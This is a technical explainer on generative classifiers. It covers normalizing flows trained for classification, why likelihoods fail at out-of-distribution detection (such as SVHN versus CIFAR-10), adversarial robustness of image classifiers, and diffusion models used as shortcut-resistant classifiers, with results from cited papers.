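Ordinary networks cannot run backwards, so engineers build flows from blocks that can, such as coupling blocks. A coupling block splits its input into two halves and leaves the first unchanged. A small ordinary network uses the first half to compute a scale and a shift for the second. Suppose the halves are 2 and 3, and the network turns the 2 into a scale of 4 and a shift of 1. The block keeps the 2 and replaces the 3 with 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. To recover the 3, a computer runs the same network on the 2 and calculates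 (13 − 1)/4 = 3. The stretching factor is the scale, 4.

To make a flow into a generative classifier, engineers give each class its own Gaussian in the latent space. Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into class probabilities, and the stretching factor cancels because it is the same for every class. If the classes are equally common and the Gaussians have a variance of 1, only the distances from z to the class centres matter:

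log-odds of A over B = (distance to B² − distance to A²) / 2

*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues, 2020) points out that this last step is naive Bayes, because the latent numbers are independent within each class. A naive Bayes spam filter has to use the words in an email even when they violate this independence assumption, but a flow can learn latent numbers that fit it better. Multiplying out the squares also shows that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant, as in the last layer of an ordinary image classifier.

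### Why likelihood alone classifies badly

The obvious way to train such a classifier is to maximise the likelihood of each image given its class. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and their classifier was only 56.8% accurate.

The flow needed an average of 3.47 bits to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, or about 10,700 bits per photograph. A model that ignored the label and gave all ten classes equal probability would lose only 3.3 bits. Almost all of the bits encode details such as the background, the lighting and the animal's pose, so getting the class right barely improves the training objective.

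When Fetaya and colleagues gave the label much more weight in training, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but the likelihood worsened by 0.07 bits per number, or about 215 bits per image. That is far more than the label can improve the likelihood. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, training for likelihood alone reached 96.9% accuracy, because the class determines much more of the image.

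Small errors can also add up over the dimensions of an image, as they can over the tokens of a text. Suppose a flow overestimates the log-likelihood of one class relative to another by 0.01 nats per dimension (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 3,072 dimensions, this shifts the log-odds by about 31, which multiplies the odds by about 20 trillion. Yet 0.01 nats is about a fifth of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 models, which looks negligible as a measure of how well they model images.

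Ardizzone and colleagues describe the same failure geometrically. Likelihood training pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their likelihood-trained flow misclassified 97.9% of images, while random guessing would misclassify 99%.

*Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes TARFlow, a flow that builds its invertible blocks from transformers, as the state of the art in image quality and scalability. But when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TARFlow's likelihoods to classify ImageNet photographs in *Flowing Backwards*, they found that standard training still gave poor accuracy. Training the flow to match the internal features of a pretrained vision model improved both its accuracy and the images it generated, but this relied on what the vision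 model had already learned.

### Accuracy against likelihood

Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained flows on full-size ImageNet photographs. Their result is old, and newer generative classifiers use diffusion models instead, but it shows unusually clearly what a classifier gains and loses by becoming more generative. They used a loss with two parts, which Ardizzone and colleagues had derived:

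loss = −(1/D) log q(x) − β log q(y | x)

The first part rewards the flow for giving the image a high likelihood, whatever its class. The second part is the ordinary log loss for the label y, which pushes the class centres apart. The weight β sets the balance between them. Plain likelihood training corresponds to β = 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, here 150,528, so even β = 1 gives the label about 150,000 times the weight it has in plain likelihood training.

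Mackowiak and colleagues based the flow's layout on ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, and compared the two. The flow needed about twice as much computation.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 3.87 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 4.13 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 4.31 |
| Flow, β = 16 | 75.5% | 17.43 | 4.15 |
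| Flow, labels only (β = ∞) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 6.75 |

A flow trained only for likelihood needed 2.59 bits per dimension. Each colour value in a photograph is one of 256, so a model that treated all 256 as equally likely would need 8 bits. The flows with β = 4 or more came within four percentage points of the ResNet's accuracy, but they needed more than 8 bits per dimension, so they modelled photographs worse than random noise would.

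### How much the calibration improved

No more than 0.3% of predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence should be wrong. The overconfidence error is the actual error rate of these predictions divided by 0.3%. The value of 3.87 for β = 1 means that about 1.2% of them were wrong, compared with 1.5% for the flow trained only on labels and 2.0% for the ResNet. All the models were overconfident, and the most generative flow was the least so.

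Other measures in the paper's appendix give weaker support. The ECE was between 0.16% and 0.17% for every model, including the ResNet. This version of ECE includes the probabilities of all 1,000 classes for each image, typically about 990 of which are below 0.1%, so it reflects little of how well calibrated a model is on the classes it considers likely. The largest gap in any confidence bin was 7.7 percentage points for the ResNet and between 3.1 and 5.5 for the flows, with no clear trend as β changed.

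More than half of the improvement in overconfidence came from replacing the ResNet with a flow trained only on labels, which cut the error from 6.75 to 5.12. Adding the likelihood term, which makes the training generative, cut it to 3.87. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of classes in the latent space explains the first reduction. They also trained the flow with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by making the training labels slightly uncertain. Label smoothing could explain part of the gap if they trained the ResNet without it. The comparison also does not show whether the flow would keep its advantage over a ResNet recalibrated with temperature scaling.

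The earlier CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence for combining the two kinds of training. The last column averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the whole range of confidence, so the many tiny probabilities do not dominate it.

| Model | Wrong labels | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, plain likelihood | 61.8% | 15.7 points |
| Flow, both parts of the loss | 10.3% | 1.1 points |
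| Flow, labels only | 8.7% | 5.6 points |
| ResNet | 6.5% | 10.9 points |

The flow trained by plain likelihood was worse calibrated than the ResNet. Ardizzone and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the flow's predictions were too noisy and inaccurate. An invertible network with an ordinary discriminative output layer had a gap of 5.5 points, almost the same as the flow trained on labels, which suggests that the invertible design mattered more than the Gaussians. On CIFAR-100, however, that network was no better calibrated than the ResNet. The flow trained with both parts of the loss was better calibrated than either on that dataset, but it mislabelled 42.6% of images, compared with 29.3% for the ResNet.

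### Fitting both classes or neither

In the ImageNet flow, classes that look alike have centres close together, and the closer two centres are, the more often the flow should be uncertain between them. Suppose two equally likely classes have centres 1.67 apart. An image at the first centre has log-odds of 1.67²/2, or 1.39, in favour of that class. This corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1, so even an image at the centre of its class gets a probability of only 80%. The flow's average confidence over all images from the two Gaussians is also about 80%. Mackowiak and colleagues report the same figure for tabby cats and tiger cats.

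A decision between similar classes can be confident, although they argue that it will always be uncertain. An image one unit beyond the first centre, on the side away from the second, gets a 96% probability of belonging to the first class. The distances are also learned, so the probabilities are calibrated only if real images of the two classes follow the Gaussians.

A flow can also distinguish an image that fits both classes from one that fits neither. An image halfway between the two centres fits both classes fairly well and gets 50% for each. An image 10 units from that midpoint, but still equally far from both centres, also gets 50% for each, though its latent density is lower by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A discriminative classifier that reports only class probabilities gives the same output for both images. Mackowiak and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cat and dog classifier.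 An ambiguous photograph has likelihoods of 6.3 for cat and 6.1 for dog, while an unrelated image has 0.014 and 0.017.

This works only if the full likelihood, including the stretching factor, is low for images that fit neither class, but flows can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Fetaya and colleagues tested their flow on blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, such as half of one image superimposed on half of another. For all 1,179 pairs, every blend passed a likelihood threshold that 78.6% of real test images passed, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images. On MNIST, only 0.5% of pairs had every blend pass.

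To find out why, they put photographs from CIFAR-10 behind the MNIST digits. The flow still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blended images again got high likelihoods. Detail unrelated to the class had caused the failure.

A wrong label is also hard to detect from an image's log-likelihood. A flow gives the correct class 99.999% probability against nine equally unlikely alternatives when the log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher under that class than under each of the others. The log-likelihoods of ordinary images vary by much more than that, so a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" still has a typical log-likelihood.

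### Corrupted images and deliberate attacks

Mackowiak and colleagues also tested the ImageNet flows on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The flows made more errors than the ResNet, and their accuracy fell further from its level on uncorrupted photographs. This contradicted earlier claims that generative classifiers cope better with distribution shift.

The flows lost slightly more certainty on corrupted images than the ResNet did. Their likelihoods also helped detect some kinds of corruption. With β = 2, the flow ranked a foggy image as more unusual than a clean one 96.5% of the time, but a snowy image only 30.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

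In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to an image so that a classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class. Mackowiak and colleagues attacked each model with 200 images and always succeeded. The flows with β = 1 and β = 2 required changes about twice as large as the ResNet did, but the flow trained only on labels was as easy to fool as the ResNet.

The two more generative flows were also almost 100% confident in the wrong class, even when the attack only had to make that class slightly more probable than the others. The ResNet's average confidence was 67%. Confidence depends on the difference between squared distances to the class centres, so it can keep rising as an image moves away from all of them, as it does when the cat image moves beyond its own centre.

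Low likelihoods could expose these attacks, but less reliably when the attacker tried to avoid detection. The chance of ranking an attacked image as more unusual than a normal one fell from 92% to 75% for β = 1, and from 77% to 37% for β = 2. The attacks evaded detection partly by reducing the image's contrast, which raises its likelihood.

Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect generative model may fail to detect such attacks. Their proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball has less than a trillionth of the volume of one that is 1% wider.

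In their example, nearly all of one class lies in the thin outer shell of a ball, and a few cases lie further in. The model spreads the class evenly through the ball. This is almost correct, but it gives the inside too little probability, and the model favours another class there. An attacker can therefore move a typical case slightly inwards and make the model confidently misclassify it. The move also makes the case more likely under the model, so a check for low likelihoods misses it.

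### What the heatmaps explain

The flow can also show which parts of a photograph contributed to a prediction. Just before its last step, it has a 7-by-7 grid of features, where each position corresponds roughly to one part of the image. The last step is invertible and preserves distances, so the squared distance to a class centre is a sum of 49 contributions. Mackowiak and colleagues turn these into a heatmap whose values add up to the log probability of the class, which is −0.39 for a class with a probability of 67.5%.

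In one photograph, the heatmaps for "bow tie" and "sunglasses" highlighted those objects, while the one for "suit" covered a large area. In another, a bird's head supported the label "limpkin", a wading bird, while its feathers looked more like an eagle's or a vulture's.

The heatmaps add up exactly, but they are not unique, because Bayes' rule includes a term that is the same for every class, and any way of dividing it among the 49 positions gives the same total. Mackowiak and colleagues chose a division that made the differences easier to see. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes this term, so the comparison between two classes does not depend on their choice.

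A discriminative network can also produce this kind of heatmap. A ResNet-50 averages its final features over a 7-by-7 grid, then takes a weighted sum for each class, so its class scores also divide exactly into 49 contributions. Mackowiak and colleagues classify heatmaps for discriminative networks as explanations added afterwards, but the difference is small for this last step.

In both models, the heatmap explains only the end of the calculation. A bright square over the bird's head shows where the evidence for "limpkin" came from, but not whether the flow responded to the beak, the colour or something a person would not notice. That depends on the deep network between the pixels and the grid, which has 55 million parameters. Looking at the individual latent numbers does not answer the question either, because rotating them together with the class centres would leave every likelihood unchanged.

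Running the flow backwards gives another kind of evidence that a ResNet cannot provide in the same way. Ardizzone and colleagues generated images from each class's Gaussian on CIFAR-10. The frog class produced only textures, so they concluded that the flow recognised frogs by texture rather than shape. But giving the label more weight made the generated images worse, so this method works least well for the most accurate flows.

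Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* by giving each class several Gaussians, which they call prototypes. A user cannot tell from a single typical picture of a blue jay whether its colour, shape or feathers matter to the classifier, but can generate many pictures from one prototype and see what they share. Some prototypes may be redundant or meaningless, so Carmichael and colleagues propose removing those with little weight. A person still has to decide what the remaining prototypes represent, as with the word lists of a topic model.

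## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Class probabilities alone cannot show that an image fits none of a classifier's classes. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested fitting a generative model to the training images and refusing to classify any image to which the model gives a low likelihood. Such an image would be an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was not in the training data.

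Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so Glow rated a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

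A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, at 1.83 bits compared with 2.96 for clothing (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet gave house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, so the problem is not limited to flows. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

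### Simple images get high likelihoods

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average colours, but the colours in SVHN vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

Suppose the training data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned it perfectly. Its log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant, which averages −0.5 plus the constant over the training data. Over unfamiliar data with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the average is −0.25 plus the same constant. The unfamiliar data therefore have an average log density 0.25 nats higher, and the difference would be 768 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions of this kind.

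Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar formula for flows that stretch the space equally everywhere. The formula is approximate, but it predicts that images of house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever parameter values the flow learns. They also raised the likelihood of images just by making them greyer. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

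Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. For any new dataset Q,

average log-likelihood = −(mismatch between Q and the model) − (entropy of Q)

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model describes Q exactly. Entropy measures how unpredictable the data are. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data by 0.10 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 0.35, so it ends up 0.25 nats higher than that of the familiar data. A likelihood threshold therefore does not distinguish data that are unlike the training data from data that are hard to predict.

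### Neighbouring pixels instead of content

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the inner workings of normalizing flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. A coupling block uses one half of the pixels to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. A larger scale raises the likelihood directly, but also lowers it by pushing the latent values away from the centre of the Gaussian. The block can avoid this decrease if the shift first cancels most of each pixel's value, so training favours blocks that predict one half of the pixels from the other.

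Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a block can predict a pixel well from its neighbours alone. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the picture shows a shoe or the digit 7. Flows trained on clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits accurately, and gave the digits high likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to remove this shortcut by making each block predict the whole top or bottom half of a picture from the other half. The flow learned another shortcut, in which its first block encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next block decoded it.

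Narrowing the networks inside the flows' blocks, which limited how much information could pass through, improved detection of unfamiliar images. Training flows on high-level features extracted from the images instead of on pixels also improved detection. The flows had the capacity to separate the datasets, because they could do so when trained explicitly to tell two of them apart, but ordinary likelihood training did little to encourage this separation.

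### The densest point is not a typical one

A CIFAR-10 model never seems to generate house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihoods. This may be because likelihood here is a density, and a region can have a very high density but so little volume that almost no samples fall in it.

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the origin is the densest point. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so for nearly every sample r² is close to 3,072 and r is between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near the origin.

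This happens because volume grows faster than density falls. When the distance doubles from 27.7 to 55.4, the density falls by a factor of e¹¹⁵², but the volume of a ball with that distance as its radius grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹.

The typical set is the set of outcomes whose log-likelihood is close to the average. In high dimensions it contains nearly all the probability, and in this example it is a thin shell that excludes the origin. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjectured that images of house numbers, like the origin, have a high density but lie outside the typical set. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images can vary in relatively few independent ways, so the model can put a high density around them and still give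 that region very little probability.

### Repairs and the cases they handle

If unfamiliar images can have unusually high likelihoods, a detector should flag images whose likelihoods are either unusually high or unusually low. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of images if its average log-likelihood is too far from the training average in either direction, with a threshold set on held-out images. The table gives the share of batches flagged by a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

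| Images in the batch | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The test works less well when the likelihoods overlap. CIFAR-100's photographs closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, and the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold could have separated them. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that in most applications, images do not arrive in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

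A likelihood ratio can be used to assess one image at a time. It compares the model's likelihood with that of a second, more general model, so features common to most images count for little. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes a background model, trained on randomly altered copies of the training data, which greatly improved detection on images and genetic sequences. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that ratios work because the entropy of the new data lowers both average log-likelihoods equally, so it cancels.

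*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, as the second model. Suppose the compressor needs 5.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 3.5 for a house number (both figures are invented). Glow needs 3.46 bits for the photograph, about 2.0 fewer than the compressor, and 2.39 for the house number, only 1.1 fewer, so the house number now looks less familiar. This correction suits unfamiliar images that are simple. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends it to diffusion models, whose likelihoods also depend heavily on how complex an image is.

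Changing the flow's prior, the distribution assumed for its latent variables, looks less promising. Nalisnick and colleagues' formula predicts the same failure with a Laplace or logistic prior instead of a Gaussian, at least for flows that stretch the space equally everywhere.

Another proposal is to account for uncertainty about the network's parameters. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) questions whether people who distrust a classifier on unfamiliar data should trust a generative model built from the same kind of network. One method of this kind trains several generative models and penalises images whose likelihoods vary between the models. It did well in its developers' tests, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce that performance.

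### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Better models might not solve the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the principle that whether an image is an anomaly should not depend on how a computer stores it, just as a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat in another file format. Densities violate this principle because they change whenever a new format stretches or squeezes the space of images.

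Suppose the brightness x of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A bright pixel at x = 0.9 then has a higher density than a dark one at x = 0.1 (1.8 against 0.2). Storing x² instead loses no information, but it gives every value a density of 1. Storing x⁴ reverses the original ranking, with a density of about 0.6 for the bright pixel and 50 for the dark one, even though all three densities are correct for their formats.

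Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any density that is positive everywhere, a reversible recoding that changes just one coordinate can make the densities equal almost any desired set of scores. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they also depend on the density.

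The argument does not apply to likelihood ratios, since recoding multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone has to choose the second distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accordingly call the ratio a principled method rather than a mere fix. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) instead proposes measuring how the log-likelihood would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The factor from recoding does not depend on those parameters, so it does not affect this measurement.

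Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that the argument does not apply to images that could never occur in the training distribution. Such images have a true density of zero, and no recoding can raise it above the density of an image with positive density. If house numbers could never appear in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would detect all of them, so the failure must come from errors in the actual models.

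Such errors can be tiny. Suppose there are a million equally likely photographs and 10,000 images of house numbers that never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the house numbers gives each of them a probability of one in a million and leaves each photograph with 0.99 in a million. It then ranks every house number above every photograph, although its average log-likelihood on photographs has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With just 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. This fits well with the explanation from entropy, because simple images fill little of the space and a model can therefore overrate them with almost no increase in training loss.

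Zhang and colleagues also criticise the typical set as an arbitrary boundary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a long run of only heads is outside the typical set, although it is more probable than any single sequence inside. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads run would give a set of the same size with slightly more total probability.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two kinds of image are completely separate, since even slight pixel noise gives every image some density. Zhang and colleagues, who assume the separation, concede that nobody can test it. But with slight noise, the true density of a house-number image would still be minute in ordinary pixel coordinates, and only an extreme change of coordinates would reverse the ranking. The coordinate argument shows that even a perfect density model is not guaranteed to rate unfamiliar images as less likely. However, model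 error seems a more plausible explanation of Glow's results on SVHN.

Both camps agree that a detector needs some assumption about the data it is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test of single inputs can beat random guessing against every possible kind of unfamiliar data. For example, moving each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre the same, makes the samples look very different but leaves the distribution of their densities under the original Gaussian unchanged.

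### Diffusion models and classifier features

The main alternatives to generative detectors reuse an ordinary classifier. Some flag images that the classifier labels with low confidence, and others flag images whose internal features are far from those of the training images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 21 such methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists OpenOOD scores for a simple method based on the nearest training features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this method scores 90.6% on unfamiliar images that resemble it and 93.0% on very different ones, but with CIFAR-100 it scores only 80.2% and 82.4%.

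Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier does not require it to learn the features needed to detect unfamiliar images. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and a feature-based detector scored 53.7%, barely above chance. Confidence is unreliable for a different reason, because a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image that contains two objects and confident about an unfamiliar one. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

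Li and colleagues also found that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed to detect unfamiliar images using its training loss. When they made a Gaussian model of image features steadily less accurate, it became steadily better at detection. They argue that this happens because detection depends on the ratio between an input's density under the unfamiliar distribution and its density under the familiar one, and a generative model provides only the second.

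Newer diffusion detectors rely on more than the loss. A common method adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that even an ideal model can make smaller errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones if the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, the same problem that arises with simple images. Its detector therefore also measures how strongly the model's intermediate features react to small changes in the input. This raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method tested, but that method also used a diffusion model, so the gain does not show how the approach compares with classifiers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) combines several statistics from the denoising process. It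 reports matching or surpassing leading detectors on images and tabular data, and its method can also identify the type of shift.

Other researchers apply generative models to features from a pretrained network. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model's plain likelihood performs about as well on these features as the leading methods, without class labels. It does poorly, however, on features from convolutional networks. Likelihood seems able to work when another network has discarded most of the irrelevant detail. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several pretrained networks, because users rarely know in advance what kind of shift they will face.

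Direct comparisons outside photography somewhat favour generative detectors, but not in every case. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a diffusion-based detector was the best overall at recognising protein families missing from the training data, but features from a discriminative model may work better for some kinds of shift. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares both types on recordings of brain activity. Only the generative detectors flagged recordings unlike the training data, while the discriminative ones flagged recordings that were ambiguous to the classifier, including familiar ones. Using both types protected against errors from unfamiliarity and from ambiguity.

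## Diffusion models used as classifiers

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that has been added to an image. Many of these models also receive a label or caption for each image, which allows them to work as classifiers. To decide whether a photograph shows a gull or a robin, a computer adds noise to it and runs the model twice, once with the label "gull" and once with "robin". The correct label should make the prediction slightly more accurate. The computer repeats this with many samples of noise, from faint to overwhelming, and chooses the label with the smaller average error. It uses the same samples for both labels because some are easier to predict than others.

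For an image x and a label y, the error is

E(y) = average of ‖predicted noise(xₜ, y) − actual noise‖²

where xₜ is the image with an amount t of noise added. If the average gives each noise level the right weight, −E(y) is a lower bound on the log-likelihood log P(x | y), apart from a constant. Treating the bound as the likelihood, and the classes as equally common, Bayes' rule becomes

P(y | x) ≈ exp(−E(y)) / (sum of exp(−E) over all labels)

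Using the bound in place of the true log-likelihood is accurate only if the gap between them is about the same for every class. In practice, researchers also change the weight given to each noise level. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) tested Google's image generator Imagen on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects. Imagen was 62.0% accurate with the weights that give the bound and 68.9% accurate with hand-picked weights that count the faintest noise less.

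The scale of the errors is also a choice. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) divides the total error by the number of dimensions and the number of noise levels. This never changes which class is most probable, but it greatly changes the probabilities. For a small image with 3,072 dimensions, dividing by that number alone turns odds of 30 trillion to 1 into a probability of 50.3%.

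Diffusion classifiers are also very slow. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), which introduced the method under the name Diffusion Classifier, used 250 noise samples per class and tested only 10,000 ImageNet photographs because the method required so much computation. A faster version uses 25 samples for every class, then 250 for the five best. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, ran this faster version on 100 ImageNet classes. It needed about 100,000 times as much computation per photograph as a ResNet-50 and was slightly less accurate (90.3% against 91.9%).

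### Shortcuts under distribution shift

The main argument for using diffusion models as classifiers despite this drawback concerns shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so a network can classify most of them from the background alone.

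Once a discriminative network has found such a shortcut, training does little to make it learn more. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the log-odds has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. This starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the background alone gives 99% confidence in the correct label. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the few waterbirds pictured over land, which a large network can memorise individually.

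Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative classifier cannot rely on the background of a bird photo alone because it has to model the bird too. They compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets. The hard test in the table measures accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon and in the worst region at a later time for FMoW. For the other datasets, it measures accuracy on the group where the shortcut misleads most, such as waterbirds pictured over land.

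| Dataset | Ordinary test, standard training | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, standard training | Hard test, best discriminative method | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair in faces) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
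| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The discriminative methods included three designed to counter shortcuts. One trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often. The generative classifiers did best on all five hard tests, but on CelebA their lead over a network trained on rebalanced classes was only half a point. On CivilComments, the generative classifier made more than twice as many errors on ordinary comments as a network with standard training did.

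The CivilComments model was an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, with the label at the start of the text, like some of the text classifiers trained from scratch. Moving the label to the end turns the same network into a discriminative classifier, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Ordinary accuracy was higher with the label at the end (91.4%, against 79.8% at the start), but worst-group accuracy was much lower (35.7%, against 61.4%). Training the discriminative version to also predict the text made almost no difference, so the generative version's benefit did not come simply from learning more about language.

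The Waterbirds result is larger but harder to interpret. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet only 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a network pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the best discriminative method's 32.9%. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

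A classifier can also do better on a hard test because it is better in general. Li and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy on the hard test against ordinary accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the discriminative ones, but further up. On CelebA and CivilComments they were above the line, which is better evidence that they handle distribution shift differently. The Camelyon results were too noisy to tell which pattern held.

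Li and colleagues also measured the training signal directly on CivilComments. The gradients from examples that fit the shortcut quickly vanished in the discriminative network but grew slightly in the generative classifier. This supports the first half of the argument, but a gradient can persist without helping the model learn anything useful about the class. A generative model can always make a training example more likely, and in flows trained only for likelihood, nearly all of the signal concerned details unrelated to the label.

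### When each approach wins

Li and colleagues used artificial data to find out which kinds of data favour generative classifiers. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. A core feature follows a Gaussian centred on y with standard deviation σ, a shortcut feature has the same sign as y in 90% of cases, and about a thousand other features are noise.

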